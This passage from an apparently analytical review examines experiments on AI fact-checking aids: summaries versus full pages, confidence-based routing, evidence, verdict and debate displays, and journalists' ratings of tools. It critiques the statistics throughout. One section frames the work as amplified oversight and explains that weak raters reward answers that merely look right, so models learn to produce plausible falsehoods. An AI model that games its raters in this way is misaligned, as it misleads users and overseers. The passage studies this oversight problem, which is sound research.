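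Accuracy was 0.3 percentage points lower with summaries than with full web pages. With 600 judgments per arm, the standard error of that difference is about 2.7 points, which gives an approximate 95% interval from 5.6 points lower to 4.9 points higher. This calculation treats every judgment as independent, but each person made six. Accounting for that would probably widen the interval, although using the same claims in both arms may narrow it a little.

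The results are therefore compatible with summaries lowering accuracy by five percentage points, which at this level of accuracy would mean losing about one in six correct answers. If the true loss were five points, a study of this size would still show no significant difference slightly more than half the time. If it were three points, the study would fail to detect it about four times in five.

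Roitero and colleagues set no non-inferiority margin, which a study needs to show that accuracy is practically equal. Their result would fail with a margin of three or even five points, because the interval includes losses of more than five points. A smaller margin needs a larger study, and researchers can calculate the required size before they begin. By the researchers' own intervals for the size of errors, the average squared error could also be as much as 0.77 higher with summaries, an increase of a quarter.

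### Could this experiment have detected harm?

A larger sample would have narrowed the interval, but the design would still have made it hard to see any harm. Someone guessing at random among six levels would be right 17% of the time, and these participants were right 31% of the time. A person who answered "Half True" to every claim would have an average squared error of 3.17, between the scores of the two arms. (The average error of such a person would be 1.5 levels, so the participants did do better on that measure.)

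The six-level scale explains some of the low scores. In *Combining Large Language Models and Crowdsourcing for Hybrid Human-AI Misinformation Detection*, Zeng, La Barbera and colleagues (2024) pooled ten people's ratings of what appear to be the same claims. The pooled ratings fell in the correct half of the scale for about 82% of claims, but matched the exact level for at most 43%. Even experts might disagree about whether a claim is False or Mostly False. Such disagreements have little to do with the format of the evidence, so they add noise that can hide the format's effect.

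The experiment also had no arm in which participants saw the claims without any evidence, so it does not show how much the full pages helped. A bad summary can only take away that benefit. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, passages added 14 points to accuracy, so bad summaries could have reduced a known benefit. Here, participants in both arms saw the same titles and extracts before they clicked on anything. If most participants decided from those, replacing the pages with almost any text would look harmless.

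The click records suggest that people read little. In about 85% of cases in each arm, the participant opened exactly one link for each of the eight claims, and in about as many, the participant never went beyond the first link in the list. The experiment therefore mostly compared one full page with one summary, although at least ten were available. It also provides little support for the idea that summaries let people take in more evidence, since few of those who had summaries used the time saved to open a second or third source.

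Participants gave mixed reports of how much they relied on the evidence. Those with summaries reported relying on it entirely in 262 judgments, compared with 241 for those with full web pages. But they also reported considering it only slightly or not at all in 92 judgments, compared with 62. Roitero and colleagues mention the first difference and describe the numbers behind the second as minimal.

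The arms also differed in pay. People with full pages received £2 and people with summaries £1.80, because the researchers expected the summary group to finish sooner. That is fair to the participants but makes the times harder to compare. Prolific tells people roughly how long a task should take, and they may pace themselves accordingly. If the researchers advertised a shorter task to the summary group, that may explain some of the 13% difference in time. The different fees also suggest that the researchers advertised the arms separately. They call the study an A/B test, which usually means a randomised comparison of two versions, but don't explain how they assigned people to versions. The two groups were similar in politics, though 40% of those with full pages were Republicans, compared with 31% of those with summaries.

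In the full-page arm, 49% of participants dropped out at the start and 10% partway through, compared with 38% and 13% in the summary arm. The researchers found no significant difference in drop-out, but the 11-point gap at the start is large enough to matter. Even randomly assigned groups stay comparable only if the same kinds of people leave both. If long web pages made impatient people leave, those who stayed would be slower and perhaps more careful than the people in the summary arm. Summaries would then appear to save more time than they do, and they would look worse for accuracy than they are. If people left before they saw any evidence, the gap would have some other cause, such as the fee or the expected length of the task.

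### Were PolitiFact's own pages among the evidence?

PolitiFact publishes its ratings, so a search for a claim it has rated may well return the rating. Two earlier experiments by overlapping teams guarded against this. *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020) gave participants a search engine that removed pages from the websites that had supplied the expert ratings. *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021) applied the same kind of filter to PolitiFact and ABC, the Australian broadcaster whose fact-checks it also used.

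Roitero and colleagues write only that Bing supplied the pages and do not mention such a filter. La Barbera and colleagues, whose claims and task design they reused, adapted the set-up of the 2021 experiment but do not mention a filter either. The researchers may have kept the filter and not thought it worth describing again.

The results make a large leak unlikely. Most people opened only the first link, and if that had regularly been PolitiFact's own article, far more than 31% of their ratings should have matched. A smaller leak is possible, including through news reports that quote a PolitiFact rating, which the filter would not have removed. It would make summaries look safer than they are, because a summary is likely to keep a short, prominent rating but could miss a decisive fact in a subordinate clause near the end of an ordinary source. Roitero and colleagues have published their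 data, so other researchers may be able to settle this by checking which pages participants opened.

### What a summary leaves out

A summary can mislead by omission even when every statement in it is true. Suppose a mayor claims that burglaries fell by 20% in a year. The police report confirms the figure but adds that the force changed how it counted burglaries that spring. A summary that gives the figure but omits the change in method is accurate, yet it will lead a careful reader to the wrong verdict. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) explains that such errors are hard to catch because the summary contains no faulty passage to inspect. In earlier experiments, participants who rejected wrong explanations had often noticed a contradiction, but an omission leaves no contradiction to notice.

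The Chicago example shows how this could happen. Roitero and colleagues print only part of the summary, and that part does not mention the hybrid board. The model may have included it further down the list. If it did not, readers missed something relevant, because anyone who prefers the hybrid board also opposes a fully elected one.

Omissions from summaries should reduce accuracy most on claims in the middle of PolitiFact's scale, where the rating depends on a qualification. On Mostly False, Half True and Mostly True claims together, people with summaries chose the right level 88 times out of 300, compared with 99 for people with full pages. On the other three levels, people with summaries were right 97 times, compared with 88 for people with full pages. Omissions would produce this pattern, but both differences could easily be due to chance, and nearly all of the difference on the middle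 levels comes from the Mostly True claims.

Llama 3 8B was a small model even in 2024, and current models write much better summaries, but they have not eliminated the problem. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that summaries by people were still more informative and more faithful to the source than summaries by models. *OmitEHR* (Lin and Welch, 2026) reports that omissions are now the most common failure found in evaluations of AI summaries of medical records. Models can also overstate results, as they sometimes did when summarising medical evidence in earlier research described in *LLM or Human?* (2026). Every summary leaves something out, which matters to a fact-checker if the missing fact decides the verdict.

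Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the harm done when summaries leave out decisive facts. If summaries dropped the decisive fact for one claim in ten, and accuracy on those claims fell by 30 points, overall accuracy would fall by only three points. An experiment like this one would usually miss that. For explanations, conditional accuracy solves the problem by separating claims where the AI's verdict is right from those where it is wrong. A summary tool gives no verdict, so researchers would have to sort the claims by whether the summary is complete.

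To measure how much omissions in summaries reduce accuracy, a fact-checker would read each source before seeing any summary and mark the facts needed to reach the verdict. PolitiFact's published articles, which list their sources, would be a useful guide. Two other people would then record whether each summary keeps, distorts or omits those facts. The researchers could then compare people given summaries with people given full pages, separately for complete and incomplete summaries. If people with summaries scored 2 points lower than people with full pages when the summary was complete, and 20 points lower when it was incomplete, omissions would account for about 18 points of the loss on claims with incomplete summaries.

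Pages that are hard to summarise may also be hard to judge in full, and a missing fact may affect judgements of some pages more than others. In a stricter experiment, researchers would therefore write two versions of each summary, identical except that one omits the decisive qualification, and show each participant one of them at random. Any difference in participants' accuracy between the versions would be due to the missing fact.

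Software could help sort summaries when there are too many to read. Karkehabadi and colleagues change one fact in the source, leave the summary unchanged, and measure how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. The drop should be noticeable if the summary covers that fact and small if it omits it. Lin and Welch instead trained a system on summaries that doctors wrote before language models were in wide use, so that it could learn which details doctors consider important. It checks a hospital summary in under 20 seconds for 3 to 13 cents. Published fact-checks could serve as similar training material, since they show which evidence a professional thought worth citing.

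Either kind of experiment should also let people open the original page from the summary, as a working fact-checker would insist on doing. In the experiment by Roitero and colleagues, the summary replaced the page. With a link to the original, some readers would find the missing fact, but searching for it would reduce the time saved.

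## Nine forms of assistance for people checking AI-written sentences

An AI fact-checking tool runs web searches, picks out quotations and writes an argument before reaching a verdict. Its designers can show people all or only part of this material. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts help. They built one assistant and showed its output to paid online participants in nine ways, while a tenth group worked unaided. They also tried letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and giving people only the rest.

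### Why check a chatbot's sentences?

The sentences in this experiment came from a chatbot, and companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. If raters can't tell a true answer from a plausible false one, they reward answers that merely look right, and training then produces more of them. The problem grows as people use models for work that is hard to check. Researchers try to solve it by giving raters AI help, an approach they call amplified oversight.

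Jain and colleagues chose fact-checking as a test of such oversight because people already find it difficult, but trained specialists can still supply reference labels. Their AI was more accurate than the participants. This makes complementarity hard to achieve, because people who are usually less accurate than a tool can improve on it only if they overrule it in the right cases. A newsroom with a very good tool would face the same problem.

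The test set contained 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Participants saw the user's question and the whole answer, with one sentence to check. In one example from the paper, the user asks why some lakes are green, and the sentence to check states that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three people trained in fact-checking labelled every sentence, and the majority verdict became the reference label. The researchers dropped any sentence that even one of the three thought needed no checking.

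Participants came from a Prolific pool the researchers had screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. Everyone, including the control group, could research the sentence online, which Si and colleagues had discouraged in their experiment.

### How the assistant works

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on checks written out by skilled raters. It works in five steps:

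1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for support and for contradictions. Each query returns about five results with short extracts.
3. It selects the most relevant quotations from those extracts. Software confirms that each quotation matches the extract word for word.
4. It explains whether each claim is accurate, citing the quotations, and gives a verdict on each one.
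5. It gives a verdict on the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim in it is accurate.

The assistant split a sentence about strawberries and vitamin C into two claims, that strawberries contain the vitamin and that they supply a significant share of the daily requirement. It quoted one source that gives an adult's requirement as 40 mg a day and another that gives the vitamin C content of 100 g of strawberries as 58.8 mg. With these quotations, a reader can judge the sentence without seeing the AI's verdict.

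To measure confidence, Jain and colleagues ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and discarded outputs that failed an automatic format check, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict among these became the AI's verdict, and the share of outputs that agreed with it became its confidence. For example, if the verdict is "accurate" in 20 of 33 outputs, the AI's verdict is "accurate" with 61% confidence. The outputs contained only two verdicts, so confidence ranged from 50% to 100%.

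The scores were fairly well calibrated, so verdicts with 80% confidence were right roughly 80% of the time. To be useful for dividing up work, the scores also have to be lower for wrong verdicts. An AI that is right 88% of the time could report 88% confidence on every sentence and be perfectly calibrated, yet nobody could tell from its scores which sentences needed a second look.

### Letting the AI decide the confident cases

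Confidence-based routing accepts the AI's verdict on every sentence whose confidence score is above a set threshold and sends the others to people. Jain and colleagues first had participants rate all 1,918 sentences unaided, with an average of 5.32 ratings per sentence. They then calculated how routing would have performed at different thresholds and chose 62%.

| Who decides | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
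|---|---|
| One person, unaided | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of unaided people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI above 62% confidence, majority vote of unaided people for the rest | 89.3% |
| AI above 62% confidence, majority vote of people with quoted evidence for the rest | 91.3% |

The threshold sent 280 sentences to people, about 15% of the total. On these sentences the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the unaided majority vote 71.3%. Both did worse than on the full set, but the AI's accuracy fell by 27 points and the people's by only 9. The gain from routing follows directly:

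gain = share of sentences sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

For unaided people, the gain is 0.146 × 10.8, or 1.6 percentage points, which is about 30 more correct verdicts. With quoted evidence, people reached 84.5% on the same sentences by majority vote, which raises the gain to about 3.5 points. Both combinations achieved complementarity, meaning they were more accurate than either the AI or people alone. Assistance without routing did not, because people who judged every sentence with AI help were more accurate than unaided people but less accurate than the AI.

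Routing also leaves some errors unchecked. The published accuracies imply that the AI made about 236 errors, 111 in the 280 sentences that people checked and 125 in sentences that nobody checked. Even perfect human judgments would therefore have raised overall accuracy to only 93.5%. A company that trains a chatbot on many thousands of ratings may be able to tolerate this. The fact-checkers whom Wolfe and Mitra interviewed all insisted on human review of a model's output, so a newsroom would more plausibly use confidence scores to decide which claims deserve the most time.

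### Nine displays and a control arm

The next experiments tested what to show people who were checking the difficult sentences. Participants rated the 611 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 75% or lower, and the main analysis covers the 280 at or below 62%. Each person took part in only one of the ten conditions.

In the table, "evidence" means the quotations the assistant selected, with links to their sources. "Reasoning" means its list of claims and its explanation of each. Everyone who saw evidence could also open the full search results. "Better" and "worse" mean a statistically significant difference from the unaided group, and the table gives percentages where the paper states them.

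| What people saw | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7%, no clear change |
| Evidence | 79.3%, better | 64.0%, no clear change | 73.3%, better |
| Evidence and reasoning | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
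| Verdict | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86%, better | Worse | 69.8%, no clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84%, better | Worse | No clear change |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9%, no clear change |

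(A figure caption in the paper gives unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but the 67.3% in its text fits the scores in the other two columns.)

The evidence display, which makes the assistant a retrieval tool, was the only one that significantly raised accuracy across the 280 sentences. Search results alone made little difference, perhaps because participants could run their own searches. The assistant seems to have helped by selecting a few relevant quotations from the results.

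The size of that benefit is uncertain. The difference between 67.3% and 73.3% has a p-value of 0.023, but the researchers compared nine displays with the same control arm. If none of the nine had any effect, the chance of at least one p-value this low could be nearly one in five. Evidence also did significantly better than the opposing outputs and the verdict with a confidence score, but not the other six displays.

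Where the AI was wrong, people's accuracy was 2.5 points higher with evidence than without, but this estimate is also imprecise. Judging by the standard errors that Jain and colleagues report for similar comparisons, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about six points to a gain of about ten. The experiment found no sign of over-reliance on evidence, but it was too small to rule out a moderate amount.

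It is also unclear what "wrong" means for a tool that shows no verdict. Jain and colleagues sorted sentences by whether the assistant's hidden verdict was right, but they acknowledge that sorting by the quality of the evidence would measure over-reliance more accurately. An assistant can find the decisive quotation and draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a reader who sees only the quotation then has good evidence. Word-for-word quotations can still mislead by omission, as summaries can, because each is only a sentence or two from a longer page.

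### Why adding a verdict made people worse

The harm from showing verdicts is much clearer. People who saw the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right. The paper's text doesn't give their accuracy when the AI was wrong, but their overall score of 69.8% implies about 45%, roughly 16 points below unaided people. This is over-reliance, and it occurred despite several on-screen warnings that the information could mislead them. Adding a confidence score did not fix the problem, even though every score in this analysis was 62% or lower.

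Jain and colleagues conclude that people over-rely on a verdict when reasoning or a confidence score accompanies it. A verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, caused no significant harm. But the evidence for this distinction is weaker than the table suggests. The largest non-significant loss was almost the same size as the smallest significant one, and when the AI was wrong, accuracy was somewhat lower than in the control arm with every display that included a verdict or reasoning. Removing the verdict from the reasoning may not change much, because an argument usually makes its conclusion obvious.

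The break-even formula from the experiments on explanations helps explain why evidence worked better. Compared with evidence alone, the display with reasoning and a verdict scored about 7 points higher where the AI was right and about 19 points lower where it was wrong. It would therefore be better only if the AI were right more than about 74% of the time, close to the break-even points of roughly 70% to 75% in the earlier experiments. The AI was right on 60.5% of these 280 sentences. Routing sends people the cases where the AI is least reliable, so its verdicts help them least there.

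When the AI was more confident about a sentence, people checked it more accurately with some of the fuller displays than with evidence. This gain was of little practical use because the AI alone was even more accurate.

The researchers tested whether people over-relied on the AI because they were rushing carelessly through the work for an hourly wage. They offered some participants a bonus equal to an hour's pay if they rated at least six sentences and got 80% of them right. Among unaided people, the bonus appeared to raise accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from about 61% to 67%, which suggests they put more effort into harder material. It did not reduce over-reliance among those who saw reasoning and a verdict. With the bonus, people shown evidence scored 72.4% and unaided people scored 68.9%, and this smaller difference was not significant.

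### Two-sided debate

For the debate condition, Jain and colleagues took the best output that called the sentence accurate and the best that called it inaccurate, and showed them together. The two sides did not reply to each other. The format resembles the two-sided explanations that Si and colleagues tested, except that each side also included search results and quotations.

Debate avoided the over-reliance that a single full output caused, but it did not make people more accurate when the AI was right. Overall accuracy was 64.9%, the lowest of the ten conditions, although the difference from unaided work could be due to chance. The simplest explanation is that many participants ignored both outputs and checked the sentence themselves. Together, the two outputs had twice as much text as the next longest display.

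The experiment is a weak test of debate in general. The researchers had not trained the assistant to argue both sides, so it may have argued poorly for the verdict it rarely reached. They also point to earlier studies in which debate helped mainly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, whereas in this experiment the judge could search the web too.

### When participants had more practice

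The wave with ten conditions had too few ratings per sentence for useful majority votes, so Jain and colleagues reran the evidence condition and invited everyone who had taken part before. They collected an average of 6.42 ratings per sentence. On the 280 sentences, individual accuracy was 75.1% and majority-vote accuracy was 84.5%. The 91.3% figure for routing with evidence is based on that majority vote.

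The comparison between 91.3% and the 89.3% for routing with unaided people therefore does not isolate the effect of evidence. The unaided ratings came from the first wave, when participants were new to the task, and each sentence had fewer ratings. In the ten-condition wave, evidence raised individual accuracy by six points. With one person per sentence, that gain would raise accuracy across all 1,918 sentences by only 0.9 points. Majority voting can magnify an individual gain, but practice and extra votes could account for some of the rest of the two-point difference.

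Unequal numbers of votes can reverse a result. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found early in their analysis of one dataset that the unaided group had 7.26 responses per question and the assisted groups about 3.15. Assistance looked harmful because the unaided panels were larger, and larger panels vote more accurately. The researchers removed the surplus responses.

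A later wave at Google DeepMind gave a fairer comparison. Participants worked unaided, with evidence, or with one of the two displays that combined evidence, reasoning and a verdict. Ratings were better than in the first wave, and evidence no longer helped significantly. Routing with unaided majority votes reached 90.4% at its best threshold, compared with 90.7% when people had evidence. The best unaided figure in the first wave was 89.3%, even though that wave collected more ratings per sentence. The fullest display, which included the confidence score, significantly lowered accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%.

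One explanation is that participants learned to find good sources themselves, so the assistant's quotations saved them less effort and corrected fewer of their mistakes. But people who stay for several rounds of a study may also differ from those who leave. If weaker or less interested participants drop out, average accuracy rises even when nobody improves. Researchers would have to follow the same people across rounds to separate learning from the effect of dropout.

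Because the waves drew on the same pool, some people may have used the assistant in one wave and worked unaided in the next, after learning methods from it such as splitting a sentence into claims and looking for contradictions. The control arm would then include people whom the tool had partly trained, which would make the tool appear less useful than it is for a newcomer. These waves also cannot show how regular use affects people's unaided skill, because that requires a test before and after.

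A tool that helps people in their first hour may not help them in their tenth, and most experiments on fact-checking tools measure only the first hour. Professional fact-checkers have far more practice than the participants in these experiments, so they may gain less from ready-made evidence and could still lose accuracy when a tool shows them its verdict. This is a prediction, because the experiments at Google DeepMind did not include professionals.

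### Does routing work on new data?

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they then measured accuracy, which they name as a key limitation. Choosing the best of many thresholds this way favors one that fits chance features of the dataset, so its accuracy will usually fall on new sentences. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because a range of thresholds below 74% beat the AI alone. A stricter test would choose the threshold on one set of sentences and measure accuracy on another.

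Jain led two follow-up studies that did this, the second at Sampura Research, a nonprofit that former Google DeepMind researchers founded to continue the work. Both found much smaller gains. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the best routing rule scored 69.3% on 952 test questions, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. The model, GPT-5-mini, was 19 points more accurate than the participants' majority vote. It was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule could have gained at most 8.9 points. The rules left at least 93% of the questions to the AI.

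Shi and colleagues looked for tasks with more room for improvement. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including questions about facts, cultural knowledge and deceptive AI behaviour. Majority votes of unaided people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 65.3% of the time. A perfect rule for choosing between them would have scored 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human group. Even when they chose the best routing rule for each combination in hindsight, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

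Routing produced better results than the averages suggest on the task closest to fact-checking, a set of factual questions that require web searches. On the 240 test questions, routing between Sonnet and unaided people scored up to 86.2%, five points more than Sonnet alone. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 89.2% alone, the best routing rule added only 0.4 points. Routing may work for factual questions when the AI and the people are about equally accurate, and add little once the AI is well ahead. Models have improved greatly since the experiments at Google DeepMind, so the original gain of 1.6 to 3.5 points is unlikely to hold for a current model checking the same sentences.

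On assistance, the follow-ups agree more closely with the original study. Shi and colleagues showed some participants up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order and without confidence scores. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, the accuracy of majority votes fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. Where Sonnet was right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points. Overall accuracy on the factual questions fell by 26 points, but the assistant couldn't search the web for those, so its suggestions were probably worse than a real tool's. Shi and colleagues also recruited the groups separately, and their records don't show whether they assigned people at random. They did not test evidence without a verdict, which they recommend as a starting point for future work.

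### Did any of the displays save time?

Jain and colleagues set out to measure accuracy. They chart the average time per sentence in each of the ten conditions in an appendix but don't use it in their results or discussion, and the study's design would make any difference hard to interpret. Participants signed up for an hour at a fixed rate, were told to value quality over quantity, and received another sentence whenever they finished one. In such a study, time per claim depends partly on how long people choose to spend, and a tool that made checking easier might lead them to check more thoroughly instead of faster.

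Comparing the pace of different waves does not show whether evidence slows people down, because the waves differed in other ways. The first wave recruited 800 hours of work and produced about 10,200 ratings, or nearly 13 an hour. The repeat of the evidence condition recruited 375 hours and produced about 3,900, or between 10 and 11 an hour. The first group rated every sentence, while the second rated only those that were difficult for the AI. The second group also included people who had done the task before.

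Shi and colleagues also compared completion times with and without assistance on each of their eight datasets, and found that large increases in time often came without a matching gain in accuracy.

Routing could save time by reducing the number of sentences that people have to check. It sent them 280 of the 1,918 sentences, a reduction of 85%. Much of that saving disappears if several people vote on each sentence. At 6.42 ratings per sentence, the 280 sentences needed about 1,800 ratings, almost as many as one person checking the full set once. For a similar number of ratings, accuracy would be 91.3% with routing, evidence and majority votes, compared with 75.1% for one unaided person per sentence.

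## Journalists' ratings of AI tools compared with their performance

Few experiments on AI fact-checking tools include professionals, but more professionals have answered questionnaires about whether a tool is useful, understandable and trustworthy. Journalists mostly rate the tools favourably, but in an experiment that also tested their accuracy, they were about as accurate with the AI's output as without it.

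### One experiment in two papers

In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) had 433 people judge eight news items with help from a simulated AI. The participants were 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists from media outlets that work with the researchers' institute. The researchers started with 600 people and excluded 167 who failed test questions.

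*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025), which reports 406 participants, must share its data with the earlier paper, so the two count as one experiment. It looks like a follow-up and doesn't mention the shared data, but both papers report starting with 600 people and excluding 167, and their test statistics for usefulness and understandability match exactly. Two separate samples would almost never produce that match.

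Some of the numbers differ between the papers. The later paper includes the journalists among the 406, while the earlier one counts them separately. The earlier paper also gives two different splits of the journalists across the three versions of the tool, but in both, no more than ten journalists used any one version.

The news items came from the fact-checking websites Snopes and PolitiFact. The researchers wrote the AI's ratings themselves and deliberately made two of the eight wrong, so the AI was right 75% of the time. Participants first rated how truthful an item was without help. They then saw one version of the tool and rated the item again:

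- **Baseline:** the article, its source and date, and the AI's truthfulness rating.
- **Highlights:** the baseline plus yellow marks on statements worth checking, blue marks on emotional language, and a readability grade of easy, medium or hard. Some earlier research had linked harder text with more reliable outlets.
- **Free text:** the baseline plus a short written explanation of why the item was true or false. People had written these explanations, so they show what a very good system might produce.

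The table gives results for all three versions together. Ratings are out of 7.

| | Crowdworkers | Journalists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before seeing the AI's rating | 73% | 88% |
| Accuracy afterwards | 82% | 89% |
| Usefulness, rated after each item / at the end | 6.10 / 5.45 | 5.84 / 5.40 |
| Understandability, after each item / at the end | 6.12 / 5.43 | 5.58 / 5.12 |
| Trust, after each item / at the end | 6.17 / 5.10 | 5.84 / 5.21 |
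| Own media literacy | 5.73 | 5.67 |

Crowdworkers' accuracy rose by nine percentage points and ended up higher than the AI's, so they achieved complementarity. Journalists' accuracy rose by one point, or about two more correct answers out of 216, which could easily be due to chance. They were already 13 points more accurate than the AI, so they had little to gain from it. On the two items that the AI got wrong, both groups became less accurate after seeing its rating, though journalists followed it less.

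Every version showed the AI's rating, so the nine-point gain can't be attributed to explanations. Some of it may come from having a second look, since no group reconsidered its answers without the AI. Isolating the effect of explanations requires comparing the versions with each other, but the accuracy tests in the 2024 paper compare journalists with crowdworkers within each version. Journalists were significantly more accurate than crowdworkers with highlights but not with free text, and Schmitt and colleagues conclude that free text brought crowdworkers close to expert level. The free-text comparison included only ten journalists, so a real gap could easily go undetected. The published statistic implies that a randomly chosen journalist would still have been more accurate than a randomly chosen crowdworker about 60% of the time.

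In the 2025 paper, median accuracy in both groups was highest with free text, but individual results also varied more. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that explanations make a tool seem more useful and easier to understand but do not consistently improve performance.

### Why the ratings rose

The effect on ratings was much clearer. A randomly chosen crowdworker from the free-text group would have given a higher usefulness rating than one from the baseline group about 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. For highlights, the figure was 60%. Journalists' usefulness ratings rose even more. With either kind of explanation, they were higher than the baseline in roughly nine out of ten such pairs, though the groups were tiny. Trust rose among crowdworkers with both kinds of explanation, but among journalists the rise was significant only in the final questionnaire.

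Part of this increase comes from the wording of the questions. After each item, participants rated the usefulness of "the explainability features presented", but the baseline version had none, so a low score from the baseline group may only reflect their absence. The question about understandability has the same problem.

The trust questions also partly measure understanding and satisfaction. One of the two statements after each item was that the participant understood what the AI does, and one of the 16 questions at the end was about satisfaction with the tool's explanations. An explanation could therefore raise people's trust scores without making them more willing to believe the AI. The other statement after each item was that the AI had classified it correctly. Because the AI was right on six items and wrong on the other two, the average doesn't show whether people trusted it at the right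 times.

The 16 trust questions had a very high Cronbach's alpha (0.95), a statistic researchers often use to defend a questionnaire. It measures how strongly the answers to the questions correlate. Answers can correlate because the questions all measure satisfaction, so a high alpha does not prove that they measure trust.

People's ratings of their own skill were no better a guide to performance. Crowdworkers rated their media literacy slightly higher than journalists did, but were 15 points less accurate without help. The questionnaire's only question about time was whether the tool would help people detect fake news faster in future, and neither paper reports how long participants took.

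The answers to the open questions in the 2025 paper are more informative. About 20% of people with the baseline version asked for more explanation of the AI's rating, compared with 10% of those with highlights and 8% of those with free text, so the explanations evidently met a demand. But participants also wanted links to the original article and references for its claims, which is similar to what professional fact-checkers had told Warren and colleagues.

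### Preferring the less helpful version

Ratings can also point to the wrong design. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, asked crowdworkers to judge from photographs whether meals contained more than a given share of fat. A simulated AI recommended an answer and explained it by either listing the ingredients it had recognised or showing four photographs of meals it classed as similar. The 65 people who received explanations used both kinds.

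People trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, and 63% preferred that version. When the AI was right, their accuracy was similar, at 81% with ingredients and 78% with photographs. When it was wrong, they were right 48% of the time with ingredients and 63% with photographs, so choosing the version most of them preferred would have let more errors through.

Preferences also depended on the task. In a second experiment, 183 other people predicted what the AI would decide instead of judging the meals themselves. They trusted and preferred the version with photographs. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that predicting the AI's answer forced people to study the explanations, while people making their own decisions could accept the recommendation without doing so. If so, asking professionals to inspect a tool's output may not show how they would judge or use it during a real check.

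### What 103 journalists approved

The largest of these surveys of journalists is in *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild* (Altoe, Pinto and Pinto, 2025), which describes a system that turns each claim into ten yes-or-no questions, five that assume the claim is true and five that assume it is false. For the claim that Wisconsin was the last state to start paying a federal unemployment benefit, one question was whether any state had started later. The system searches the web for each question, summarises the pages it finds and answers yes, no or unverified. It then uses the answers to reach a verdict and writes an article explaining it.

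The researchers recruited 103 people through Prolific who gave their occupation as journalist, and 93% of them had fact-checking experience. To avoid prejudice about AI, they told participants the study was about making fact-checking more explainable and trustworthy. Participants read a description of the process and a worked example, then rated the system's output for five claims. They did not check any claims themselves, with or without the system.

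Ninety-three percent of the journalists rated the process's trustworthiness as adequate or better, including 31% who chose "adequate" and 62% who rated it higher. Only 38% thought the selection of sources was highly or exceptionally transparent. The journalists' comments concentrated on how the system chose sources and dealt with bias, which are therefore areas for its designers to improve.

In about 86% of their ratings, journalists judged that the summary gave at least adequate support for the verdict. But a persuasive summary of a wrong verdict would also score well on this question. The final system's verdict was within one step of the professional label for only 70% of claims in a mixed set from three fact-checking organisations, even after the researchers filtered out two difficult kinds of claim.

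Participants also compared the system's summaries with ones written by human fact-checkers. They judged the system's summary at least as credible and rigorous in 81% of ratings, but found that the two agreed on the facts in only 67%. If both figures cover the same summaries, then in at least 14% of ratings participants found that the facts differed but still judged the system's summary no less credible. The human summary may sometimes have been wrong, but the ratings can't be used to determine which was right.

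The journalists never compared fact-checking with and without the system, so their approval does not show whether the system saves time or keeps verdicts accurate. They also did not experience the 15 to 16 minutes it took per claim on an ordinary laptop, a delay that might have changed their opinion.

### A usable tool and missed errors

Thinh and colleagues had 22 people check a whole article using their browser extension, FYI. The participants, recruited through university mailing lists and research networks, read an article about the film industry alongside a dataset of 1,724 films. Of the six claims the researchers had planted in the article, three were accurate, two were misleading and one could not be settled with the data. Participants could ask for an automatic verdict, question a chatbot, search the data or draw their own charts.

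Afterwards they completed the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire that asks people to rate ten statements on a five-point scale, such as whether a system is easy to use or needlessly complex. Researchers convert each answer to a score from 0 to 4, so that higher is always better, then add the scores and multiply by 2.5. The result runs from 0 to 100 but is not a percentage. Someone who gave only neutral answers would produce a score of 50, and products typically average about 68.

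FYI scored 74.1 on a usability scale, which Thinh and colleagues describe as good. With 22 people, the 95% interval is about 68 to 80, so FYI's usability could be anywhere from average to very good. The scale helps designers find out whether people struggle with an interface, but it doesn't measure whether they reach the right answers.

Participants also completed the NASA Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire that asks about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. The original version weights these six by their importance to each person, but many studies just average them. FYI's average score was 3.1 out of 7, a moderate load. A low score may mean that a tool has removed tedious work, or that people have stopped checking its output. The question about performance doesn't distinguish the two, because someone who believed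 a misleading claim may feel they did well.

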